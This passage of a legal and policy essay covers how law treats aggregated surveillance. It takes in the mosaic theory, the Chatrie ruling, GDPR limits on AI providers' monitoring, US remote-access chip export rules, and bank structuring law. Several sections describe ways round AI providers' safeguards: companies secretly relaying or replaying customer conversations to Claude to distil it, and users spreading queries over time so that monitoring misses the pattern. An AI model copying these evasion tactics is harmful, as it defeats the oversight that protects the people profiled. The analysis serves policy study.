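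Critics object that courts can't apply the theory consistently. Orin Kerr, a law professor, asked in a 2012 article how long monitoring must last, which methods to count together, and whether to combine observations by different agencies. A police officer may not know on Monday whether the monitoring will amount to a search by Friday. David Sentelle, a federal appeals judge, objected on logical grounds in the Jones litigation, arguing that if one observation on a public road is not a search, no number of them can be.

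Sentelle's argument depends on each observation having a value of exactly zero, but a single sighting of a car outside a clinic reveals a little, and thirty sightings reveal a pattern. Kerr's objection is harder to answer, because a contractor that summarises posts by 20,000 people would want to know whether the limit is 20 people or 20,000, and the theory doesn't set one. But courts often have to draw a line within a range, and they could reasonably start with the extreme cases.

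### How the Supreme Court decided Chatrie

The police had far less data in the US Supreme Court case *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, officers got a warrant ordering Google to check its location records for phones within 150 metres. Google first supplied anonymous data for an hour around the robbery, then two hours of movements for a shorter list of phones, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. An appeals panel held that this was not a search because Chatrie had voluntarily exposed only two hours of data to Google.

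On 29 June the Supreme Court ruled that it was a search. The vote was six to three, according to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026). Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, rejected the idea that protection begins only once an intrusion "goes too far". People have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their phones' location records, so obtaining even a short extract counts as a search. The court sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

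Chatrie avoids Kerr's question for location records because it protects every piece, so nobody has to count days or hours any more. That doesn't help when each piece is unprotected. The mosaic theory is most useful in cases like that of the contractor, who collects posts that people published for anyone to read. Chatrie doesn't establish that 50 public posts become private when somebody puts them together, which a court would have to hold to call the collection a search.

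Aggregation still matters in Kagan's reasoning, because she considered what Google held as well as what the police took. Google recorded a phone's location about every two minutes, and the police could pick any period they liked from this enormous store. A short extract from a nearly complete record is different from an officer happening to see someone in the street. The same argument might apply to a government that searches a ready-made database of files, even if it opens only one.

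Chatrie also limits the third-party doctrine, the rule that people lose constitutional protection for information they give to a company. The court thought that phone users don't "share" their location in the ordinary sense, and it compared location records to emails and documents stored online. Conversations with an AI model look similar. If lower courts agree, police will usually need a warrant to demand them from a provider. The Fourth Amendment does not stop the provider from reading them, because the provider is a private company.

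### Data that the government buys

In the government's view, an agency that buys data needs no warrant because it isn't demanding the data from anyone. Bang and Gallagher reported in *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance* that the brokers who sell browsing and location data to US agencies get it from advertising markets and other commercial tracking systems. In a 2022 report, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence found that agencies treated such data as "publicly available information". It also acknowledged that the data can reveal intimate details and that people can misuse it to pry into private lives.

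Chatrie concerned a warrant, so it didn't settle whether the government conducts a search when it buys data from a broker. Kagan wrote that police intrude on privacy when they "demand the information", and a broker that sells its data has not received a demand. But she also described the search as gaining access to the records, and a buyer gains access too. An agency could argue that people agreed to an app's terms and the app maker was free to sell their data. The counterargument is that few people who check the weather on their phone expect to be giving their movements to the government.

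Legislators could close the gap without waiting for the courts. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required a court order for many of these purchases, but it did not become law in that Congress. Montana restricted its own agencies' purchases in 2025. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* quotes Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, who thinks the department's existing policies are enough to avoid a regulatory vacuum. Those policies may restrain officials, but the department can rewrite them, and the people described in the data generally can't enforce them.

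The difference in oversight may help explain Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. According to the New York Times, as cited by Bang and Gallagher, Anthropic agreed to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which has its own court, but refused to allow analysis of unclassified bulk commercial data on Americans. Data that is easier to obtain may be more worrying when a model analyzes it, because fewer people outside the agency check what happens to it.

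American law offers the contractor's 20,000 people little protection at any stage. The posts are public, the agency can buy further data, and state privacy laws such as California's exclude much of what people publish themselves. In Europe the posts remain personal data, and the contractor needs a legal basis to collect them.

### Conversations that other companies passed to Claude

In the invented case, the user hides its purpose from the provider, but in 2026 Anthropic described AI companies that hid a second provider from their users. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and showed customers the answers as if its own Kimi model had written them. DeepSeek looked for requests from certain programming tools and relayed some of them to Claude. Xiaomi answered customers with its own model, but saved the conversations and later replayed them to Claude to produce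 training material.

The conversations contained whatever the customers had entered. One user, who Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese military, believed they were using Kimi. They submitted footage of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. Engineers working for a Chinese police bureau used DeepSeek to build a tool that compared people's movements with police records. Xiaomi's traffic included names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users, in at least a dozen languages.

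If the GDPR applied, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi would be controllers for the copying and training, regardless of the role stated in their contracts, because they chose to reuse the conversations for their own ends. Where a business had hired one of them as a processor, passing the data to another company without the business's permission would also break the rule on subcontractors. Purpose limitation would also be a problem, because someone who asks for help with code did not share that code so that a rival company's model could generate training data from it.

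It is less clear that the GDPR applied. It would cover Xiaomi if, for instance, Xiaomi offered its service to people in the EU. Many of the conversations came through services that Europeans and Americans commonly use to reach different models, but Anthropic does not establish where the affected people lived. China's Personal Information Protection Law generally requires a company to notify people and get their separate consent before it gives their data to another company that will use it for its own purposes. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot notified its customers. These accounts also come from Anthropic, which competes with both companies.

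Customers had almost no way to find out. A Kimi user might have noticed an unusual turn of phrase, but couldn't have inferred that the request had gone to an American company through a fake account. Xiaomi's customers had even less to go on, because Xiaomi's own model wrote their answers and the copying came later. Someone who used a routing service had that service, Xiaomi and a reseller between them and Claude.

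A business that had entered its clients' personal data would still be a controller towards those clients. It would have to show that it had chosen its supplier carefully and was not responsible for the deception. A European firm that picked an unfamiliar free model without checking its terms might struggle to show this.

Anthropic's ordinary contract would make the account holder the controller and Anthropic the processor, but these accounts were in false names, so Anthropic didn't know whose instructions it was following. Its staff later examined the conversations to find out who was behind them. Because they did this for Anthropic's own purposes, Anthropic would be a controller for the investigation. It discovered the misuse by reading private data belonging to people who had never chosen to deal with the company.

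### How privacy law limits monitoring

Privacy law therefore restricts both the contractor's profiling and the monitoring that might reveal it. A controller should collect only the personal data it needs and may keep them only as long as it needs them, though the GDPR sets no fixed time limit. A provider that wants to keep queries for a year has to explain why 30 days would not be enough, and it can point out that some users spread their profiling over months. A regulator could reply that nearly all the records concern honest customers.

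Providers rely on several legal grounds for monitoring. The most important is legitimate interests, which OpenAI and Anthropic have cited in their European privacy policies as a basis for preventing abuse. To use this ground, a provider must have a real interest, the processing must be necessary to serve it, and the rights of the people affected must not outweigh it. Fraud prevention counts as one such interest under the GDPR's introductory text. Providers can also cite a legal obligation when a law requires them to keep or report something, and sometimes the need to perform their contract with the customer.

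To monitor a business customer's queries against the customer's wishes, a provider has to act as a controller and justify the monitoring by its own interests or those of the victims. If it monitored them as the customer's processor, it would be acting on the customer's instructions, and the contractor could instruct it to stop.

A provider relying on legitimate interests also needs a specific exemption to process information about a person's health, religion or political opinions. One exemption covers information that people have clearly made public themselves. It would cover many of the posts in the contractor's queries, but not a patient's details in a hospital's queries or what an informer wrote about a priest. A provider looking for files on religious leaders would therefore be searching for information it is least free to keep.

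The Clearview ruling complicates this, because if a hotel monitors its guests by leaving a camera on, a provider that stores each customer's queries to check later is probably monitoring its customers. Such monitoring may well require an impact assessment when done on a large scale. A provider that closes accounts automatically may also have to offer customers a human review, because the GDPR restricts important decisions made by a machine alone.

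Governments also request stored records. According to the US Supreme Court, in 2016 Google received its first warrant for the location records of everyone near a crime scene, and it received 982 such warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 Google moved these records onto users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. This protects innocent passers-by, but the police can't use the records to find a robber. Similarly, an AI provider that agrees to keep no text protects innocent users' privacy, but it can't give investigators that text to help them find someone who misused the model.

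Under the compromise described earlier, the provider deletes the text and keeps only a score or a list of components, which fits the GDPR's principle of data minimisation. But a customer who loses an account has a right to see the personal data behind the decision, and by then the provider would have deleted most of it.

The people in the contractor's files also have a right of access, so any of them could ask the provider whether it holds data about them. The provider could not easily answer because its logs are organised by customer, and the GDPR doesn't require it to gather extra information just to identify someone. To answer reliably, it would have to index its records by every person mentioned in them, which would give it a much larger version of the contractor's database.

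## Does export control law treat access to a model as an export?

US export control law does not generally treat a query to a hosted model as an export. The law regulates goods, software and technical information that leave the country or reach a foreign national, and a hosted model stays on the provider's server. But in November 2026 the US government began requiring licences for data centres that let Chinese companies use large numbers of advanced chips remotely. Unlike usage policies and the GDPR, the new rule sets a numerical limit and adds up use across sites.

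### Items, destinations, users and uses

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply mainly to dual-use items, meaning civilian products with possible military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the country it is going to, the recipient (the end user) and what the recipient will do with it (the end use).

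Sensitive items have classification numbers, such as 3A090 for the most powerful AI chips. Countries fall into groups, and Group D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20, including China, Iran and North Korea. The bureau also keeps an Entity List of companies and organisations, and anyone sending them US items usually needs a licence. An end-use control can apply even to a harmless item, for example if the exporter knows the recipient will use it to make chemical weapons.

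These rules still apply to an item after it leaves the United States. They cover reexports, which take the item from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which change its user or its use within one foreign country. Many foreign-made chips also fall under the regulations because their makers used American technology.

A company can export technology without shipping anything, for example by emailing controlled technical data abroad or by releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States (a "deemed export"). SEMI (2026), the chip industry's trade association, lists phone calls, factory tours and computer access among the ways such a release can happen. It counts as a release only if the foreign national actually learns the technology or sees the code. Someone who asks a model to summarise social media posts sees neither its code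 nor its weights, the billions of numbers produced by training that determine how it answers.

A model's answer could still be an export if it contained controlled technology, such as unpublished details of how to make a controlled item. But the regulations exclude published information. If a user gets 40 published facts from a model and assembles them into a dangerous design, each answer may fall outside the regulations.

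### The cloud computing opinions

Companies have relied for years on the bureau's advisory opinions about cloud computing. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, summarises them. In January 2009 the bureau concluded that the regulations did not cover the service of providing computing power over a network, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. It likewise took the view that a company exported nothing by letting foreigners use a program on its American server, as long as they could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

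The 2009 opinion also treated customers as the exporters of data they produced with rented computing power, because they got the main benefit. Export law therefore gave the company running the computers little reason to ask what the work was for. A Chinese company that needed a licence to import a chip did not need one to rent the same chip by the hour in another country.

However, the regulations cover some services. An American person or company needs a licence to knowingly support the making of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or certain foreign military intelligence agencies. "Support" includes performing a service, so a provider that knew its model was helping a foreign chemical weapons programme could break this rule without exporting anything.

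The government has also used export controls to restrict access to particular models. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after an export control directive about access by foreign nationals, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The directive weakens the claim that access to a hosted model is never subject to export control, but it does not clarify what the general rules require of other providers.

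Restrictions based on nationality are also hard for a provider to apply, because nothing in a query reliably shows whether the person who sent it is a foreign national.

### The control on model weights

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to control the models themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a licence requirement for the weights of certain advanced closed models, meaning models whose developers do not publish the weights. The requirement did not cover open-weight models or any closed model trained with fewer than 10^26 computing operations, as King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains.

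The framework, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, also included a warning to companies that rent out computing power, according to AGORA's archived copy of the text, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). If a customer from outside a short list of countries wanted to train a model powerful enough to fall under the control, the company should ask whether the customer meant to export it. If the customer then exported it without a licence, the company risked having "aided and abetted" the violation.

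The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded most of it, including the classification for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Even if the control had been in force, it would have covered sending the weights abroad but not using them to answer questions. It would have applied, for example, if a provider's employee had emailed the weights to Beijing. A company that distils a model never receives its weights, and may train its own with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

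### The November 2026 rule

The new rule took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule to stop companies from getting around restrictions on chips by using the chips remotely in third countries. "Super intelligence" is the government's new official term for AI.

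The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), still controls chips. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The rule therefore restricts remote access as an end use of the chip, but does not treat it as an export. Wiley's lawyers similarly conclude that the rule narrows the bureau's old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it.

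A volume is significant if its aggregate total processing performance (TPP) exceeds 12 million. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or about 335 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Leading AI companies train their largest models on tens of thousands of chips, so the rule also covers much smaller projects.

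The duty to count falls first on whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips. If a data centre starts serving such companies after receiving its chips, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must get the licence. Morrison Foerster note that this applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale.

**Use at several sites** counts towards one total if the data centres are "linked", meaning they share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider keeping the computing power that serves Chinese companies separate.

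Subsidiaries count wherever they are, because the test depends on the ultimate parent. The bureau had already taken this approach to chip sales. Its guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that the licence requirement covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026). Data centres must now investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

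"Knowledge" in these regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from wilful avoidance of the facts. An exporter is judged on what it knew at the time of the transaction. A chip seller that ignores obvious signs that a buyer has a Chinese parent company can't defend itself by saying it was never told.

Data centres that already served such companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Those that don't get one "face future export restrictions", so the threat is mainly to their supply of new chips. The bureau will decide applications case by case and is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January.

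The bureau exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, because it considers them less of a threat to national security. These systems often profile enormous numbers of people, so the exemption shows that the rule is not meant to protect privacy.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the recipient plans to do with them. The bureau thinks chips sent to these countries are more likely to be diverted elsewhere. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

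### An example on either side of the threshold

Suppose a company in Singapore with a parent in Beijing rents H100s from a data centre operator in Japan to train and run its own models. The operator knows who owns the company. No other Chinese company uses the operator's data centres.

| Arrangement | Aggregate TPP | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 750 chips at one site | about 11.9 million | No |
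| 770 chips at one site | about 12.2 million | Yes |
| 385 chips at each of two linked sites | about 12.2 million | Yes |
| 385 chips at each of two unconnected sites | about 6.1 million at each | No |
| 385 chips for each of two subsidiaries, at one site | about 12.2 million | Probably |

With 750 chips, the operator needs no licence under this part of the rule. If it then wants to give the customer another 20, it must apply for a licence, even if those chips have been in the building for a year.

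The fifth row is less certain because the bureau refers in one passage to access for "an entity" and in another to computing power for "companies". If the limit applied to each entity separately, a parent could stay under it by renting through several subsidiaries, which would defeat much of the rule's purpose. A cautious operator would apply the limit to the combined total for all customers with parents in the listed countries, even if the customers are unrelated.

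The threshold does not add up use over time, because TPP measures speed. A customer that rents 750 chips for a year gets about 50 times as much computing as one that rents 770 for a week, but only the second is above the threshold. A company can therefore train a fairly large model by staying below the limit for long enough, just as a user can spread queries out until the provider has deleted the early ones.

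Still, a data centre operator has an easier job than a model provider trying to link queries. The operator rents out a known number of chips under a contract and can look up the customer's owners in company registers, all without reading anything the customer writes. Owners can hide behind nominees, but a false ownership record is a specific claim that an investigator can check.

### Does answering queries count as providing computing power?

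When an AI model answers a customer's query, the provider's chips do work for that customer. The phrase "direct or indirect access" is broad enough to describe this, and the bureau wants to restrict computing power for running advanced models as well as for training them. On that reading, a provider would need a licence if it used an overseas data centre to answer enough queries from Chinese companies.

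The narrower reading is more convincing. The bureau describes the targets as data centres that "remotely supply significant volumes of compute", and it wants to stop Chinese companies from training their own advanced models on American chips. A customer who sends queries can't load a program onto the provider's chips or choose what the chips train. The threshold would also be hard to apply to queries, because thousands of customers share the chips that answer them. A customer who reserved a fixed block of capacity for its own queries would be closer to someone renting chips.

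Even on the broader reading, few customers would reach the threshold. By Anthropic's figures, Alibaba's copying campaign averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day. If each answer contained 2,000 tokens and one H100 could produce 500 tokens a second, about 75 chips running continuously could have generated them all, which is a tenth of the threshold. These assumptions are rough, and long programming tasks would need more chips, but this campaign, the largest reported so far, might not have counted as significant. The contractor in the surveillance example, at one query a second, would need perhaps two chips.

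The location of the chips matters too. The regulations define an in-country transfer as a change of user or use within a foreign country, and the bureau says it wants to control computing power in foreign data centres. A provider that answers queries on chips in Virginia is not exporting them, so the new rule appears not to cover it, whoever sends the queries.

### What Congress has done

The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department clearer authority over remote use. Li (2026), in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill in mid-January 2026. The vote was 369 to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). House passage alone did not make the bill law, but the November rule did not depend on it because the bureau issued the rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

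The November rule restricts what foreign data centres do with chips. If Congress passed a law allowing the department to regulate remote access to any controlled item, the department could in principle classify advanced models as controlled again and require licences to use them, even on American servers. That would come much closer to treating a query as an export.

The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026) reported in early December that Congress was considering stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill. The final form of the controls was not settled.

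The government has also loosened some controls. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to export certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes this decision and the interest in restricting cloud access as "mixed signals" about what the United States is trying to accomplish.

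According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), the H200 policy obliges exporters to require the companies that receive the chips to screen their own customers and end users. The aim is to keep people on US prohibited lists, or with ties to foreign militaries, from using the chips remotely. Because the government can refuse the next licence, a licence can pass a know-your-customer duty down a supply chain in a way that ordinary terms of service rarely do.

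### Does copying by query defeat chip controls?

The United States restricts chip exports to slow China's progress in AI. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) argues that distillation undermines this strategy because a Chinese company with fewer chips can collect answers from an American company's model and obtain part of an ability that cost billions in computing power and research to develop. According to figures cited in the article, the United States has about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China has 14 percent, yet Chinese models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average since 2023.

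That comparison does not show how much of the catching up came from distillation. The article describes several other ways to get American computing power, including smuggling chips, renting data centres in third countries and having engineers carry training data to South-East Asia. Chinese companies such as Moonshot also do original research. The article also says that outsiders can't easily measure how much a particular campaign improved a model.

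A company that copies a model still needs chips to train the new model on the answers, and many more to serve millions of customers. Chip controls can limit how widely a Chinese company sells a distilled model, even if they don't stop the company from making it. They may also make copying more attractive, since a company short of chips has more to gain from buying answers than from repeating the original research.

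The November rule does little about distillation because it limits how many chips a Chinese company can rent abroad, and distillers don't rent chips from the provider whose model they copy.

Copying also affects accountability later, because no provider can monitor how other people use a distilled model if its developer publishes the weights. Just Security cites research suggesting that distilled models can keep much of the original's ability while losing some of its safeguards.

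### Penalties for distillation

In September 2026, the security agencies issued a joint advisory that accused six Chinese firms of distillation and warned companies about the practice, but it imposed no penalties. Just Security had earlier proposed three stages of punishment.

The first would put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. The government would need only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that they had acted against US national security or foreign policy interests. Exporters would then need a licence to send them any item covered by the EAR, and the government would normally refuse. But a listing mainly restricts the supply of items. If an answer from a hosted model is not an item, a listed company could still receive answers without anyone breaking export law. The article acknowledges a similar weakness with computing power rented through intermediaries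 or overseas data centres. It also notes that listed Chinese companies have created new subsidiaries within weeks.

In the second stage, the president would declare a national emergency over the theft of AI capabilities. The government could then bar American cloud companies from supplying these firms with computing power for training, and freeze the assets of individual engineers and the resellers who run the false accounts. Sanctions on resellers would be especially useful, because resellers today usually stay in business after a provider bans their accounts.

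Full blocking sanctions on the companies would come last. These generally prohibit Americans from providing services as well as goods, so they would cover answers to queries. An American provider that answered a sanctioned company's queries could be liable even if it didn't know who was asking. That liability would give providers a strong reason to check identities, but it would also penalize them for being deceived.

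Other proposals rely on criminal law. In testimony to Congress in May 2025, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, recommended criminalising intentional distillation that violates a provider's terms of service. That would let a private company change what counts as a crime by rewriting its terms. Prosecutors could instead try existing laws on trade secrets or unauthorised access to computers, but they would struggle to bring defendants from China to court.

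Distillation is a standard technique, as Just Security acknowledges, so banning it would also affect many honest developers. The proposed penalties are easier to defend if they apply only to companies that use false identities and deliberately evade a provider's defences, since companies can distil models without doing either.

Just Security also discusses an accusation of hypocrisy, since American AI companies trained their own models on material scraped from the internet, often in ways that may have broken rules too. This makes their complaints about theft less persuasive, but it doesn't refute the claim that copied abilities could strengthen China's military. A more practical objection is that China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earth minerals, as it has done before.

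The low standard of proof is also a problem because most of the evidence comes from the accused companies' competitors. "Reasonable cause" may be enough to put a company on a list, but the company would have good reason to ask for evidence checked by someone other than a competitor.

### The surveillance contractor under export law

If the agency, the contractor and the provider in the surveillance example are all American, export law hardly applies to the 20,000 files, because nothing leaves the country and summaries of public posts are not controlled technology, even if a foreign employee of the contractor reads them. The result is much the same if the contractor is in France and works for a French client.

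The client's identity could change this. If the contractor worked for a Chinese military intelligence unit and the provider knew it, the provider could need a licence under the rule on supporting such units, even though it exported no item. This rule fits aggregate harm better than any other part of export law because it depends on whom the work benefits, not on what a single answer contains. But the bureau wrote it for military intelligence services, and many of the users Anthropic has described worked for police forces or intelligence services that may be civilian. In 2024 the bureau proposed extending its controls to such bodies.

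In 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security put Hikvision, SenseTime and other Chinese companies on the Entity List over the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. The listing made it harder for them to buy American components, but it did not turn every service they might use into an export.

Where export law does apply, the maximum civil penalty is $374,474 per violation, according to the Compute Law Blog, or twice the value of the transaction if that is higher. People who wilfully break the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years. A company can often owe a civil penalty without having meant to do anything wrong, but the government must prove knowledge where the rule requires it.

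Ignorance is also less of an excuse under export law than under providers' contracts. The bureau's know-your-customer guidance tells exporters not to "self-blind" by cutting off information that would normally reach them about a customer or its plans. An AI provider that deletes all its customers' queries is open to a similar criticism, although it may have good privacy reasons for doing so. But under the same guidance, an exporter that sees no warning signs has no general duty to verify what a customer tells it. The contractor's 40,000 requests for summaries contain no such signs, so the provider could follow the guidance carefully and still help to make the files.

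## How do other fields count many small acts as one?

Export rules for data centres now specify when many small amounts of computing power count as one large amount. Banking, DNA synthesis and statistics have dealt with similar questions for longer. US banks add up a customer's cash deposits, makers of synthetic DNA worry about customers splitting up dangerous orders, and holders of statistical databases limit how much all their answers together can reveal about one person. The fields differ in who adds up the acts, over what period, what that party has to know first, and who bears the consequences when the total is too high.

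### Cash at the bank

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 lets the US Treasury require financial institutions to report on their customers. Under a 1972 rule, a bank must report any cash transaction of more than $10,000. The reports go to FinCEN, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, and are not accusations of wrongdoing.

A limit on single transactions is easy to avoid, so in 1987 the Treasury told banks to add transactions together. The current rule, *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. Transactions at all its domestic branches count together.

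Suppose a woman deposits $6,000 at one branch in the morning and $6,000 at another in the afternoon. If the bank knows that both deposits are hers, it must report $12,000. If she makes the second deposit the next day, the bank doesn't have to add the two together. If two couriers make the deposits for her on the same day, the bank must add them only if it knows whom the couriers work for. Companies with a common owner raise the same difficulty. FinCEN once ruled on a case in which one person owned three incorporated businesses and regularly used one company's account to pay the others' expenses.

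Banks must also file suspicious-activity reports, which cover much of what the daily total misses. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) explains that a bank must report transactions totalling at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that a customer designed them to avoid a cash report. This practice, known as structuring, can involve any amounts, at one or more banks, on one or more days. Deposits just under $10,000 do not by themselves require a report.

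The law punishes both financial institutions and their customers. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties that year against TD Bank, a Brink's subsidiary and a casino. A customer who structures transactions can go to prison for up to five years, or ten if the activity is part of an illegal pattern involving more than $100,000 in twelve months, according to FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*.

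### A bank that knew in pieces

Each employee of a bank may know only part of what matters. The best-known case on whether to combine their knowledge is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough handed a teller between two and four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

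The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees", so if three employees each knew one part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all of it. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts. It acquitted McDonough, and the two head tellers on trial also went free. The appeals court approved the instruction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge into compartments and shouldn't escape responsibility by doing so.

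The case is narrower than it sounds, because the employees' pooled knowledge was about whether the law required a report for a withdrawal by several cheques. Nobody had to piece together what McDonough was doing, since one teller saw all the cheques at once and handed over a single lump sum. The court stressed that these were single transactions and declined to decide what a bank must do about several visits in a day. Two years earlier, in Anzalone, it had held that a bank committed no crime by failing to report purchases spread over many days when it did not know that the customer was structuring them.

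Pooled knowledge was not enough to convict the bank. The jury also had to find that an employee wilfully failed to file a report or that the bank showed "flagrant organizational indifference". It had evidence of both. A former teller testified that a head teller had once deliberately not reported McDonough because he was "a good customer", and staff had speculated that McDonough was a bookmaker. The doctrine also does not extend to every kind of case. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to let the government combine what different employees knew to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims.

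An AI provider could be in the Bank of New England's position if its billing staff knew who a customer was and its safety staff knew what the customer was asking. The surveillance contractor's provider is not in that position, because none of its employees knows anything about the files. The ruling also covers only knowledge held within one company, so it would not justify combining what the provider knows with what the cloud platform knows.

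### The gambler and the limousine

In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack at a casino in Reno, Nevada. He came back a week later with $100,000 in cash, and an official told him that the casino would have to report a cash payment of more than $10,000 but could take a cashier's cheque without a report. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks, where he bought cheques for less than $10,000 each, all from different banks.

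No bank could have added these purchases up, because each saw only one. But Congress had made structuring a crime in 1986, and prosecutors charged Ratzlaf. He admitted he had meant to avoid the reports but said he had not known this was illegal. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court accepted his defence by five votes to four. The statute punished only "willful" violations, which the majority read as requiring the government to prove he knew structuring was unlawful.

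Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that structuring is "not inevitably nefarious". A shopkeeper might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Others might keep deposits small because they fear that a report will attract burglars, or because they don't want a former spouse to learn how much money they have. The government never claimed that Ratzlaf's cash came from a crime.

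Congress reversed the result within months. According to the Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, an amendment that took effect in September 1994 removed the word "willful" for this offence, so prosecutors now have to prove only that a person acted to avoid the report. The majority's worry was still reasonable. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax examined cases in which the Internal Revenue Service had seized money over structuring, and found that in about nine out of ten the money came from legal sources. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019.

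FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024) counts about 1.3 million suspicious-activity reports that mentioned structuring, more than a quarter of that year's total.

### What the reports cost and what they find

US institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports and 21.5 million cash reports in fiscal year 2025. FinCEN emphasises how often these turn up in investigations. The main subject appeared in at least one filing in 88.6 percent of the cases that IRS criminal investigators opened that year, but only 11.7 percent of their investigations began with a filing. The lower figure is a better guide to how much wrongdoing the reports uncover, because with 26 million new reports a year, many people who run a business or handle cash will be in the database anyway. The higher figure is still relevant because a report can help an investigator find accounts in a case that began with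 a tip.

Banks dismiss most of their own alerts without reporting them to the government. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by a trade group for large banks, found that participating banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed 640,000 suspicious-activity reports. Among banks that kept track, a median of 4 percent of those reports led to a follow-up question from law enforcement. If that rate applied to all 640,000 reports, roughly one alert in 625 would have led to a question.

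This is close to the earlier estimate that about one in 480 of the Magnet detector's flags would be correct. The two figures measure different things, since a follow-up question doesn't prove a crime and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank. Still, banks have for decades used a monitoring system in which the great majority of alarms produce no result, and they manage by paying people to check them. The surveyed banks employed more than 14,000 people on this work and on sanctions compliance, and spent about $2.4 billion.

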